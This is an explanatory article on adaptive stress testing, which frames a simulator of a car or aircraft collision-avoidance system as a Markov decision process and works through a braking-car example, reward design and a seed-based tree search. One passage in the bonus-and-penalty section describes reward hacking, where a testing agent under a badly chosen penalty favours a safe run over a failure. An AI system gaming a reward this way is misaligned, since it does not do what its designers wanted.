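# Safety testing of autonomous systems as a Markov decision process over simulator states

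## Simulators, Markov decision processes and the ways systems are tested

An autonomous system senses its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person's instructions. Examples include self-driving cars, factory robots and the computer that tells pilots how to avoid an approaching aircraft. Before anyone relies on such a system, its makers look for conditions under which it breaks a safety requirement. One way is to run it inside a simulator and let a second algorithm control its surroundings, such as the pedestrians and the wind, and the errors in its sensors. That algorithm earns a reward when the system fails. This approach treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices step by step, but the rule that leads from one state to the next exists only as code to run.

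The *system under test* is the controller or machine whose failures engineers are trying to find. The *simulator* is the program that runs this system together with a model of its surroundings. A *disturbance* is anything in those surroundings that the test can vary, and the *testing agent* is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances.

### Why engineers test in simulation

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* that simulation works before a physical prototype exists and puts no real worker or passenger at risk. It also avoids the slowness of road testing. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) used New York's taxi fleet as a benchmark. Its 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, one for every 134 million miles. If such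 crashes occur independently and at random, the probability that self-driving cars exactly as dangerous as the cabs would drive *m* million miles without one is e^(−*m*/134). So 123 million miles without such a crash give only 60% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as the cabs, and 95% confidence takes about 400 million. Koopman and Wagner also ask whether simulated driving is accurate enough, which no search inside the simulator can determine.

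A failure usually arises from the interaction between a system and its environment over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. This requirement concerns the vehicle and the pedestrians together, so the test has to cover both. The test also has to cover a period of time, because a failure can build up over several steps. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, gave the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors leads the controller to make one bad decision after another until the aircraft collide.

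The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a factory worker who performs six steps, each one of four possible actions, which makes 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Including walking speed and two coordinates for where the worker puts the part down, with only five values for each, raises the total to 512,000 behaviours. A fast simulator might get through that many runs, but every further step multiplies the number by four.

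The system itself is often a *black box*, meaning that testers can run it but not inspect it. Corso and colleagues also use the term for systems that testers can inspect but that are too complex to reason about, such as a neural network with millions of weights.

### The Markov decision process

A board game will do as an example. A player moves a counter along a track and must land exactly on the last square; a roll that overshoots leaves the counter where it is. Each turn the player chooses to roll one die or two. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this game with five parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *γ*⟩:

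- *S* is the set of states, here the squares on which the counter can stand.
- *A* is the set of actions: one die or two.
- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the transition probability, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for an action in a state. A reward of −1 per turn makes short games better than long ones.
- *γ*, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 1, the tenth turn matters as much as the first.

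"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. How the counter reached square 20 does not affect where it goes next.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "roll two dice until fewer than seven squares remain, then one". The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run, so a game of twelve turns has a return of −12. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of algorithms that look for the policy with the highest expected return by playing many games and shifting towards the choices that led to higher returns.

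### A transition function that exists only as code

Sutton and Barto (2022), whose textbook is the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguish between a distribution model, which lists every outcome with its probability, and a sample model, which only produces outcomes. Their example is the sum of two dice. A distribution model would be a table of the odds, from 1 in 36 for a total of two up to 6 in 36 for a seven, while a sample model would just roll the dice. They add that sample models are often much easier to obtain.

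A driving simulator is a large sample model. Its physics, its traffic and the car's own software jointly determine what happens next, but the rule they produce could not be written out as a table. A rule for the next state that exists only as code to be run is called an *implicit transition function*. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) need just three calls to use one.

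| Call | What the simulator does | What it supplies to the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Initialize | Returns to a start state | The state from which each run begins |
| Step | Applies one action, moves one time step forward, and reports the probability of that step and whether the new state is a failure | A sample from the transition function, and the raw material for the reward |
| IsTerminal | Reports whether the run has reached a failure or its maximum length | The end of the run, and with it the last term of the return |

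The tester supplies the rest of the Markov decision process. The actions are the inputs that the simulator's step call accepts, and a separate reward function turns the simulator's outputs into a number. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets the discount factor to 1 because its runs always end after a finite number of steps and a discount would distort the likelihood of the whole run.

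General-purpose learning software now has much the same structure. Gymnasium is a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, and the documentation of its central class, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, describes two main calls, `reset()` and `step()`. The `step()` call returns two flags for the end of a run: "terminated" when the run reaches an end state of the MDP, and "truncated" when something outside the MDP, usually a time limit, cuts it off. This distinction is useful for safety testing because a crash is a termination and a run that times out without one is a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page describes the class as an imperfect reconstruction of an MDP with several components missing. For example, the class has no methods or attributes for transition probabilities or a discount factor. A tester who wants to know how probable a failing run was has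 to add that output.

Learning algorithms don't need the missing table because they estimate the value of an action from the runs in which they tried it. *A sparse sampling algorithm for near-optimal planning in large Markov decision processes* presents a method that plans near-optimally in any MDP using only a simulator of it, even if the state space is infinite. Some simulators let the caller place the system in any chosen state, while others can only restart from the beginning. According to Corso and colleagues, many reinforcement learning algorithms work with the second kind, but most path-planning algorithms need a simulator that can either start from any chosen state or replay parts of a run exactly.

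### The system under test as part of the environment

When safety testing uses reinforcement learning, the learner is the testing agent, an adversary that picks disturbances to make the task as hard as possible for the system under test. That system is part of the environment, along with the road and the weather. In most other uses of reinforcement learning, a self-driving car would be the learner and the street its environment.

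Lee and colleagues write the simulator state as *s* = [*μ*, *z*], where *μ* is the internal state of the system under test and *z* the state of its surroundings. One time step then has two halves:

*μ*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ = M(*μ*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

*z*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁ = E(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

In the top line, the system M takes its latest observation *o*, updates its memory and takes an action *a*, such as braking. In the bottom line, the surroundings E respond to *a* and to the disturbance *x*, and produce the next observation. The action in the MDP is the disturbance *x*, not the car's action *a*, which the testing agent sees as part of the transition.

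The Markov property holds only if the state includes the system's memory. Suppose a car smooths its last few readings of a pedestrian's position. Two runs can then have the same street, speeds and pedestrian at some moment and still diverge, because the cars have stored different readings. The Stanford AI Lab explains in an overview of the field that when the state is complete, the testing agent can choose each disturbance based on the current state alone.

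An MDP allows the same action in the same state to lead to different outcomes, but testers often remove this randomness. In the pedestrian-crossing simulator of Koren and colleagues, the disturbances include every random quantity, from the pedestrian's acceleration to the noise in the car's sensors. A given sequence of disturbances therefore always produces the same run, and an engineer can replay a failure exactly.

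A run that ends in a failure state receives a higher reward than one that does not, and most versions of the reward add terms for how close a non-failing run came to failure and how probable the disturbances were. According to the documentation of AdaStress, an open-source testing package under a NASA licence, the user supplies a system, a simulation whose random variables follow a modelled probability distribution, a criterion for failure and, preferably, a measure of distance to failure. For an aircraft encounter, the random variables might be the pilot's intent, wind and sensor noise, and the distance to failure is the distance between the aircraft.

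### Three different tasks

"Testing for failures" can mean three things. Let **x** be a sequence of disturbances, *f*(**x**) the run it produces, and *p*(**x**) the probability of that sequence under a disturbance model, which engineers build from data or expert judgement.

*Falsification* is the search for any **x** whose run breaks the requirement. A single example is enough, however far-fetched.

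*Finding the most-likely failure* means finding the sequence with the highest *p*(**x**) among all those that break the requirement. This is useful because a sufficiently hostile environment can nearly always cause a crash. As Lee and colleagues observe, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid it. Falsification might return that case repeatedly. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most-likely failure by treating the simulator as an MDP.

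*Estimating the probability of failure* means computing the chance that a run breaks the requirement when the disturbances follow *p*. Regulators and certifiers need this number most. Estimating it well requires many failures, while the other two tasks each require only one good example.

The probability of the most likely failure is a poor estimate of the total probability of failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, say that the most likely failure provides a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each failing run, but not the sum of those probabilities. If a million other runs also fail, each a hundredth as likely as the most likely one, together they are ten thousand times as likely as it is.

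### The conventional methods

The simplest alternative is for an expert to write scenarios by hand, such as a child running out from behind a parked van or a lorry braking on a wet road. A parameter sweep extends this by running one scenario over a grid of values. Ten walking speeds and ten starting distances make 100 runs, but six parameters with ten values each make a million, so sweeps vary only a few parameters. Hand-written scenarios need little computation, are repeatable and are easy to explain to a regulator, but they cover only what their author thought of. Limiting a sweep to a few parameters can also leave out the interaction that causes a rare failure.

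Random testing, also called direct Monte Carlo testing, draws disturbances from a fixed distribution and counts the failures. If the distribution matches the real world, the share of failing runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and nobody has to design a reward. But when failures are rare, the method needs many runs. As with the taxi fleet, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million runs with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. The method also doesn't learn from earlier runs, so a near-collision has no influence on what it tries next.

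Expert hazard analysis needs no simulator. International safety standards such as ISO 12100, for machinery, require a hazard analysis before a system goes into service. In 2021, Huck and colleagues reported that this analysis still relied largely on human reasoning, experience and checklists in industrial robotics. More structured methods include hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which analysts go through a system diagram with a list of guide words that prompt them to imagine deviations, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which works from a diagram of who or what controls what. People can think of hazards that a search in a simulator would miss because the simulator doesn't model them. But human reasoning copes badly with growing complexity, and diagrams are too abstract to show whether a particular movement of a robot arm would cause a collision.

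Model checking, the exhaustive method, checks a requirement over every state that an explicit mathematical model of the system can reach. In lecture slides from the University of Illinois (2026), the safety condition is that no reachable state is unsafe. If the model has finitely many states, a program can visit them one by one. For continuous systems, tools often compute a region that contains all the reachable states but is usually somewhat too large. If that region contains no unsafe states, the model is safe; if it does contain some, the alarm may be false. Simulation errs in the opposite direction, because it visits only some of the reachable states and so can miss unsafe ones. According to teaching slides from the University of Pennsylvania, the set-based method is reliable when it finds a model safe, and simulation is reliable when it finds one unsafe.

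Only an exhaustive method of this kind, or a mathematical proof, can establish that no failure exists, but the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with a hundred values each make 10²⁰ combinations. This growth is called state-space explosion. Engineers therefore simplify the model or check one part of the system at a time, but the guarantee then covers only the simplified model or that part. Black-box components are also hard to check exhaustively. Lee and colleagues received the aircraft collision-avoidance system they tested as a compiled program with hidden internal state. They could run it immediately, but to use a model checker, someone would first have had to write a separate model of the system.

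## A braking car worked by hand

A car drives towards an obstacle along a row of cells, starting four cells away. At each step, its sensor detects the obstacle with probability 0.9 and misses it with probability 0.1. The controller stops the car permanently after two detections in a row, so that a single false alarm can't halt it. After any other reading, the car moves one cell closer. The car fails if it reaches cell 0. The controller is the system under test, the sensor reading is the only disturbance, and the testing agent acts by choosing the reading.

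S stands for a sighting and M for a miss. A run ends after two S's in a row or after the car has moved four times, so there are twelve possible runs. Logarithms here are natural.

| Readings | Outcome | Probability of each run | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | Stops 3 cells away | 0.81 | −0.211 |
| MSS | Stops 2 cells away | 0.081 | −2.513 |
| SMSS | Stops 1 cell away | 0.0729 | −2.619 |
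| MMSS | Stops 1 cell away | 0.0081 | −4.816 |
| SMSM, SMMS, MSMS | Crash | 0.0081 | −4.816 |
| SMMM, MSMM, MMSM, MMMS | Crash | 0.0009 | −7.013 |
| MMMM | Crash | 0.0001 | −9.210 |

Eight of the twelve runs crash, with a total probability of 0.028. Three of them tie as the most-likely failure.

### What the state has to contain

The MDP's state must include more than the car's distance from the obstacle. The car can reach distance 2 after the readings MS, SM or MM. A sighting at that point stops the car if it came by MS, but lets it roll on to distance 1 if it came by SM or MM. The same action at the same distance can therefore lead to different distances, although nothing is random once the agent has picked the reading.

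Treating the difference as chance doesn't fix the model, because a transition probability is supposed to be a property of the simulator and this one depends on the agent's policy. Under random testing, 47% of the cars that reach distance 2 have just had a sighting (0.09 out of 0.19), so a tester could assign a 47% chance that the next sighting stops the car. But that chance is 100% if the agent always opens with MS and zero if it always opens with SM. An algorithm that estimates the value of "sighting at distance 2" from such runs averages safe stops with runs heading for a crash, and the average shifts as the agent's behaviour changes.

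Adding the controller's counter, which is 1 after a sighting and 0 otherwise, restores the Markov property. The car then has seven driving states, from distance 4 with counter 0 down to distance 1 with either value. With "stopped" and "crashed" that makes nine. (The three stopping places count as one only while the outcome is all that matters. A reward that uses the remaining distance has to keep them apart.)

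Many simulators don't reveal a counter like this. The tester can instead use the whole list of past actions as the state, because in this car the readings so far determine both the distance and the counter. More generally, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that if the agent controls all the randomness, the initial state and the history of actions are enough to determine the simulator's current state, even when the simulator looks non-Markovian from outside. Lee and colleagues use a history of random seeds the same way for an aircraft simulator with hidden state.

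Using histories is wasteful, though, because an algorithm treats SM and MM as different even though both lead to the same state, distance 2 with counter 0. What it learns after one does not carry over to the other. The waste is trivial when the car starts four cells away, but from twenty cells there are 41 states and 28,656 complete runs. Koren and Kochenderfer addressed this with a recurrent neural network, which takes in the previous action at each step and updates a running summary. For the braking car, a good summary would amount to the distance and the counter.

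A search can find failures even when the state is incomplete. In the pedestrian-crossing test of Koren and colleagues, the neural network found collisions although its input included only each pedestrian's relative position and velocity, not the smoothed estimates stored by the car's tracker. In the braking car, the failing run SMSM can be written as a rule on distance alone (sighting at 4, miss at 3, sighting at 2, miss at 1), because the car never visits a distance twice. An incomplete state does make it harder to estimate which rule is best.

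### From a product to a sum

The most-likely failure is the solution of a constrained problem:

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure state.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the product of probabilities has to be turned into a sum. Taking logarithms does this, since log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the run with the largest product also has the largest sum. The agent therefore receives log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step, which is −0.105 for a sighting and −2.303 for a miss. Two sightings and two misses add up to −4.816, the logarithm of the run's probability, 0.0081.

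Logarithms also let a computer handle very small probabilities. A run might have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to store as a standard 64-bit floating-point number, but its natural logarithm, about −921, is easy to store.

The same conversion appears in model checking. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give each transition a length of −log *p* and prove that the most probable path to a target is then the shortest path. A shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find this path, but it needs the full graph of states and transitions, which is not available for the simulators AST is meant for.

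Two modelling choices can change the answer, and the first is the disturbance model. The sensor above misses independently at each step, but real sensors tend to miss in bursts. If a miss raised the chance of another miss to 0.4, SMMS would have probability 0.0216 and would be the single most likely failure. The nine states would still be enough, because they record the last reading.

The other is the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, late misses carry a smaller penalty than early ones, so SMSM scores −3.94 and MSMS −4.34, although they are equally likely. Both of the 2019 crossing studies trained their neural networks with a factor of 0.99. Over 50 steps, that makes the penalty for a disturbance at the last step about 61% of the penalty at the first.

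### How large the bonus and the penalty must be

The sum of log-probabilities accounts only for a run's likelihood, so another term must enforce the constraint that the run ends in failure. Lee and colleagues add a bonus *R*_E when it does and subtract the miss distance *d* when it doesn't. A failing run then returns log *p* + *R*_E, and a safe run returns log *p* − *d*.

With no bonus and a fixed penalty *D* for every safe ending, the best failing runs return −4.816, and the most likely safe run, SS, returns −0.211 − *D*. The failing runs return more only if *D* exceeds 4.605, which is log 100, because SS is a hundred times as likely as SMSM. With a penalty of 4, the highest return goes to SS, in which the car sees the obstacle twice and stops, so an agent that learned perfectly would produce that run. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which an algorithm collects reward without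 doing what its designer wanted.

Now let the penalty be the remaining distance in cells. SS stops three cells away and returns −3.211, and SMSS comes next with −3.619. The best failures still have −4.816 before any bonus, so *R*_E must exceed 1.605. In general, if **x**\* is the most-likely failure, the condition is

*R*_E + log *p*(**x**\*) > log *p*(**x**) − *d*(**x**) for every safe run **x**.

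A tester doesn't know **x**\* before the search but can still choose a large enough bonus. The right-hand side is never above zero, so any bonus larger than −log *p*(**x**\*) is enough. If no run lasts more than *T* steps and no action has a probability below *p*_min, then *T* × log(1/*p*_min) is at least that large. For the car this gives 4 × 2.303 = 9.21, which is more than enough.

The fixed penalty must be larger when the system is better. If the sensor misses once in 1,000 readings, SS becomes a million times as likely as the best failure, and the penalty must exceed 13.8. If a test team set the penalty to 10 for the old sensor and kept it for the new one, the optimum would move from a failure to a safe run.

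In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) write the penalty for a safe ending as minus infinity, which satisfies the condition whatever the probabilities are. In practice, the penalty must distinguish near misses from wide ones for the learner to improve, so the earlier crossing test used a large finite penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between car and pedestrian.

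Lee and colleagues mistakenly treat two different objectives as equal in their published derivation. They first write the return as a sum of log-probabilities, plus the bonus or minus the miss distance. They then replace the sum with the product of the probabilities but leave the bonus and miss distance unchanged. With no bonus and a fixed penalty of 1, the sum gives SS −1.211 and SMSM −4.816, so the safe run scores higher. The product gives SS 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 and SMSM 0.0081, so the failure scores higher. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a gap of 1 is always enough to rank a failure above a safe run in the product version, but no fixed gap is always enough in the sum version because log-probabilities have no lower limit.

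Exponentiating the whole return gives the correct product form, which is *p* × e^(*R*_E) for a failing run and *p* × e^(−*d*) for a safe one. Each cell of remaining distance therefore multiplies a safe run's score by about 0.37. The two published objectives rank the failing runs identically, since every failing run gets the same bonus. Lee and colleagues say that the gap between bonus and penalty must be "sufficiently large", without saying how large, and with a large enough gap both objectives have the same winner. The method still works, but the derivation doesn't specify what numbers a tester should use.

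Anyone copying a formula from this literature should also check the signs. Koren and Kochenderfer print the reward for a safe ending as −α − β × distance, with α = −100,000 and β = −10,000. As printed, this gives the agent a reward of at least 100,000 for a safe run, and more for a wider miss. In the survey by Corso and colleagues, the penalty for a step, which the search is meant to minimise, is printed as log *p* instead of −log *p*, so the search would favour the least likely disturbances.

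### Why the action must fix all the randomness

So far the readings alone have determined the outcome. Suppose instead that the brakes fail in 2% of stops, causing a crash, and that the agent still chooses only the readings. The most likely failure is now that the car sees the obstacle twice and its brakes fail, which has probability 0.81 × 0.02 = 0.0162, twice that of SMSM.

The agent maximises expected return, but no value of the penalty *D* leads it to single out this failure. Choosing SS returns −0.211 − 0.98*D* on average, because 98% of those runs end safely. Choosing SMSM returns −4.816 every time. If *D* is above 4.70, the agent chooses SMSM and the more likely brake failure goes unreported. If *D* is below 4.70, it chooses SS, but that sequence nearly always ends in a safe stop.

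Keeping the best single run instead of the best average causes the opposite error. If the brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, SS followed by a brake failure has probability 0.000081, a hundredth of SMSM's. But the reward depends only on the readings, so that run scores −0.211 and ranks first.

Making the state of the brakes part of the action and adding its log-probability to the reward fixes this. With the 2% brakes, the most likely failure then scores −0.211 − 3.912 = −4.123, which is correctly higher than −4.816. Corso and colleagues say that reinforcement learning handles uncontrolled randomness naturally. This is true in that it can still find a policy with a high expected return, but that policy need not contain the most likely failure.

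### When probabilities become densities

When a sensor reports a distance in metres rather than "seen" or "missed", its readings have a probability density, and any exact reading has probability zero. Most AST rewards for continuous disturbances add log-densities instead of log-probabilities, and several statements that were true of the braking car no longer hold.

A normally distributed distance error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a density of 3.99 per metre at zero error, and the logarithm of that density is +1.38. In millimetres the same density is 0.00399, with logarithm −5.52. Changing the unit shifts the score of every step by the same 6.91, so it can change the order of two runs only if their lengths differ. In metres, a crash after fifty error-free steps scores 69 and one after ten scores 14, so the search ranks the slower crash higher. In millimetres the scores are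 −276 and −55, and the quicker crash ranks higher. The bound on the bonus also fails, because it relied on log-probabilities never exceeding zero.

Step length causes a related problem. In one experiment, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer found a collision in a coarse simulator with ten steps of half a second, then transferred it to a fine simulator with fifty steps of a tenth of a second by repeating each action five times. Both runs last five seconds, but the fine simulator adds five log-densities to the score for every one the coarse simulator adds, so the two scores are not on the same scale.

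A change of variable can alter how runs rank by likelihood, even when they are of equal length. If a pedestrian's walking speed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 metres per second, all speeds have the same density. If the same pedestrian is described by the time taken to cross a four-metre road, the density at two seconds is four times the density at four seconds, so the fastest walker becomes the "most likely" one although the pedestrian has not changed. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) makes the same point about fitting statistical models, where a suitable change of variable can move the maximum to any chosen value. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) uses geometry to define a density whose maximum is the same in all coordinates.

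Mathematicians who study continuous random motion deal with the zero probabilities by putting a thin tube around each path, comparing the chances that the motion stays inside each tube, and letting the tubes shrink. *Most Probable KAM Tori in Stochastic Hamiltonian Systems Driven by Multiplicative Noise* (2026) explicitly defines a most probable path relative to tubes drawn in particular coordinates. A tester can do something similar by fixing a tolerance for each disturbance, say one centimetre, and using the probability of landing within it. Each disturbance then has an actual probability, so an extra step can again only lower the total. The result depends on the tolerances, so they belong in the test report.

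The two 2019 crossing studies avoided units by using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the average one in standard deviations. It is zero for the average action and never negative. Using it in place of a log-density can change which failure scores best. Suppose one run has a single push of four standard deviations, and another run of the same length has four pushes of one each. A normal distribution makes the four small pushes about 400 times as likely, because its log-density falls by half the square of the distance, which totals 8 for the single push and 2 for the four. Koren and Kochenderfer subtract the distance itself, so the two runs tie at 4. Koren and colleagues subtract log(1 + distance), which comes to 1.61 for the single push and 2.77 for the four, so the less likely run scores better.

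That last formula also penalizes small disturbances heavily. Koren and colleagues report that their tree search left small amounts of sensor noise in every step, and that in one scenario setting the noise to zero would have raised the return from −131 to −71. The penalty for a deviation of a tenth of a standard deviation is 0.095 under their formula and 0.005 under a normal distribution. At least part of the gap between the two returns therefore comes from the reward rather than from how improbable the noise was.

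### Three methods on the same car

Nine states are easy to check exhaustively. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the rule for the probability of failure *v*(*s*) from each state. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a safe final state. Everywhere else it is the average of *v* over the next states, weighted by the probability of each disturbance. The calculation starts next to the obstacle and works backwards.

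| Distance | Previous reading a sighting? | Probability of failure from here | Probability of the likeliest failure from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | No | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.109 | 0.081 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 4 | No | 0.9 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.028 | 0.0081 |

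The last column uses the same recursion but takes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. One pass thus gives both the exact failure probability and the most likely failure. It also shows a design flaw, since a car one cell away with no previous sighting will crash whatever its sensor does next. The *v* column can also be used to sample failures in proportion to their probability, as road-traffic tests do.

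This took fourteen simulator calls, one for each reading in each of the seven driving states, assuming that the tester can place the car in any state. The calls turn the implicit transition function into an explicit table. For larger systems, the table soon becomes too large to build. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer used a coarse grid with 900 states per vehicle, which makes 810,000 combinations for two vehicles and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five.

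Random testing needs no table and no access to the state. It crashes the car about once in 36 runs. Estimating the failure probability to within about 10% takes around a hundred crashes, or some 3,600 runs. With the sensor that misses once in 1,000 readings, the failure probability falls to about 3 in a million, so a single crash takes about 334,000 runs on average and the 10% estimate takes 33 million.

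Crashes are much harder to find by random testing in a realistic version of the braking car. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, consider an automatic braking system whose camera takes 20 images a second and recognises an obstacle in 99% of them. If a crash requires a full second of misses and the misses are independent, its probability is 0.01²⁰, and it would take about 10⁴⁰ random runs to produce one. The misses would not be independent if low sun shone into the lens. In their simulated test, where a car follows another that brakes suddenly, 10,000 random runs produced no crash.

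The agent chooses the sensor readings, so a search does not have to wait for the sensor to miss. Even an agent that flips a fair coin for each reading crashes the car in half its runs, whether the real sensor misses one time in ten or one in a thousand. Finding a likely crash is harder. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried a crude sampler that crashed their car in 748 of 1,000 runs, but the average log-probability of those crashes was −178. A sampler that adapted to earlier results crashed it in 52 of 100 runs, with an average of −42. The log-probability term in the AST reward is meant to push a search toward likelier crashes.

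On the braking car, a successful search returns one failing run, such as SMSM, and its log-probability of −4.816, but not the overall failure probability. The run's own probability of 0.0081 is 29% of the true total of 0.028, and the search result doesn't show that two other failing runs are equally likely or that five more exist. Han and colleagues met the same limitation in model checking, where the most probable failing path is often far less probable than the bound it is meant to refute. They therefore collect the most probable paths until their total probability exceeds the bound. The braking car's three likeliest failures have a total probability of 0.0243, which is enough to refute a claim that it fails at most 2% of the time. Han and colleagues found that the number of paths needed can grow doubly exponentially with problem size for a protocol in which networked computers elect a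 leader.

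## Searching an aircraft simulator whose state is hidden

The braking car's counter was easy to add to the state because it was visible. The testers who first used adaptive stress testing could not read the memory of the system they were testing, a prototype of the computer that keeps airliners from colliding.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the United States required such a system after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules, and it gave more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore backed a successor, ACAS X, which looks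 up each situation in a table and picks the instruction with the lowest expected cost. Its designers computed the table by solving an MDP whose actions are the instructions to the pilot. A stress test places the finished system inside a second MDP, where the actions are disturbances.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and the journal version followed in 2020. The researchers wanted to know how near collisions could still happen with ACAS X, and they reported their findings to its developers. The FAA supplied each prototype as a binary, a compiled program with one function to initialize it and another to move it forward in time. The program stores a lot of information between steps. For example, it receives the other aircraft's altitude only in 25-foot increments, so it estimates the climb rate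 from a series of readings. These stored estimates are part of the simulator's state, like the braking car's counter, but the binary doesn't expose them.

### A seed for every second

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula, called a pseudorandom number generator, that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Lee and colleagues used the seed as the action in their MDP.

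At each step, the testing agent supplies a seed. The simulator resets its random number generator to that seed and draws a disturbance from the disturbance model, such as one pilot starting a left turn while the other descends a little faster. It then advances the aircraft and the ACAS X binary by one second. It returns the probability density of the disturbance, whether a near collision occurred and the miss distance, but not the disturbance itself or the positions of the aircraft.

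The state of the MDP is the list of seeds so far. To return to the situation after seeds 7, 52 and 19, the tester restarts the simulator and supplies the same seeds in order. Every random quantity comes from the generator, so the aircraft end up in the same places and the binary holds the same estimates. This fails if any component draws random numbers from somewhere else. Otherwise the method requires very little of the simulator. Lee and colleagues point out that large simulators often consist of many modules that each keep their own state, and that setting one global seed is much easier than collecting all those states.

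The drawback of searching over seeds is that they are only labels, so seed 53 is no more like seed 52 than seed 9,000,000 is. If seed 52 makes a pilot turn towards the other aircraft, the agent can't select a slightly sharper turn and has to keep drawing new seeds until one produces it. The same seed may even produce a different manoeuvre in another branch of the search, since the disturbance model depends on the current state. The search also treats two lists of seeds as unrelated even when they bring the aircraft to almost the same positions. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) add in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the results don't apply to any other starting position, so a tester who wants to cover many encounters has to start each search from scratch.

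Rare disturbances also stay rare when an agent picks seeds uniformly, because this is the same as random testing. In the example of the braking car, whose sensor misses once in 1,000 readings, an agent that chooses the readings directly can produce a miss at any reading, while one that chooses seeds needs about 500 runs to get its first miss. The seed-choosing agent can then keep the seeds up to that miss and try new ones from there, and it would reach a crash after somewhat more than 1,000 runs in total. Random testing takes about 334,000 runs because both misses must occur in the same run.

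### How the tree search chooses seeds

Keeping a promising opening and varying what follows is the job of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an algorithm that had become famous for playing Go. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, each branch is a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. The search stores how often it has visited each node *s*, written *N*(*s*), and how often it has tried each seed *x* there, *N*(*s*, *x*). It also stores *Q*(*s*, *x*), the average reward collected from that point to the end of the run. One pass in the 2020 version goes as follows:

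1. **Widening.** At a node it has visited before, the search decides whether to draw a new seed. It does so if the number of seeds tried there is below *k* × *N*(*s*)^*α*. Lee and colleagues used *k* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.
2. **Selection.** A brand-new seed goes first. Otherwise the search takes the seed with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c*√(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*)), and moves on to the next node.
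3. **Expansion.** When it reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds one node for it.
4. **Rollout.** From there it picks seeds at random until the run ends.
5. **Update.** It works back up the branch and adjusts each average. If a seed has averaged −900 over two passes and the third returns −600, the new average is −800.

Widening limits the number of seeds the search draws. There are so many possible seeds that, without this limit, the search would draw a new one on every visit and never test any of them enough to show whether it was good. The second term in the selection formula is the exploration bonus, which favours seeds tried less often. With *c* = 100, the value in these experiments, a seed tried 4 times in 100 visits gets a bonus of 107, and one tried 25 times gets 43. The search therefore picks the less-tried seed unless its average return is more than 64 points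 lower.

The algorithm uses averages to guide the search but outputs a single run. The best run usually appears during a rollout, and the tree doesn't store rollouts, so the algorithm separately records the highest return so far and the full list of seeds that produced it. Keeping the best single run gave the wrong answer for the car with unreliable brakes, where the agent controlled only the sensor. It is safe here because the seeds fix all the randomness and the reward accounts for the probability density of every draw.

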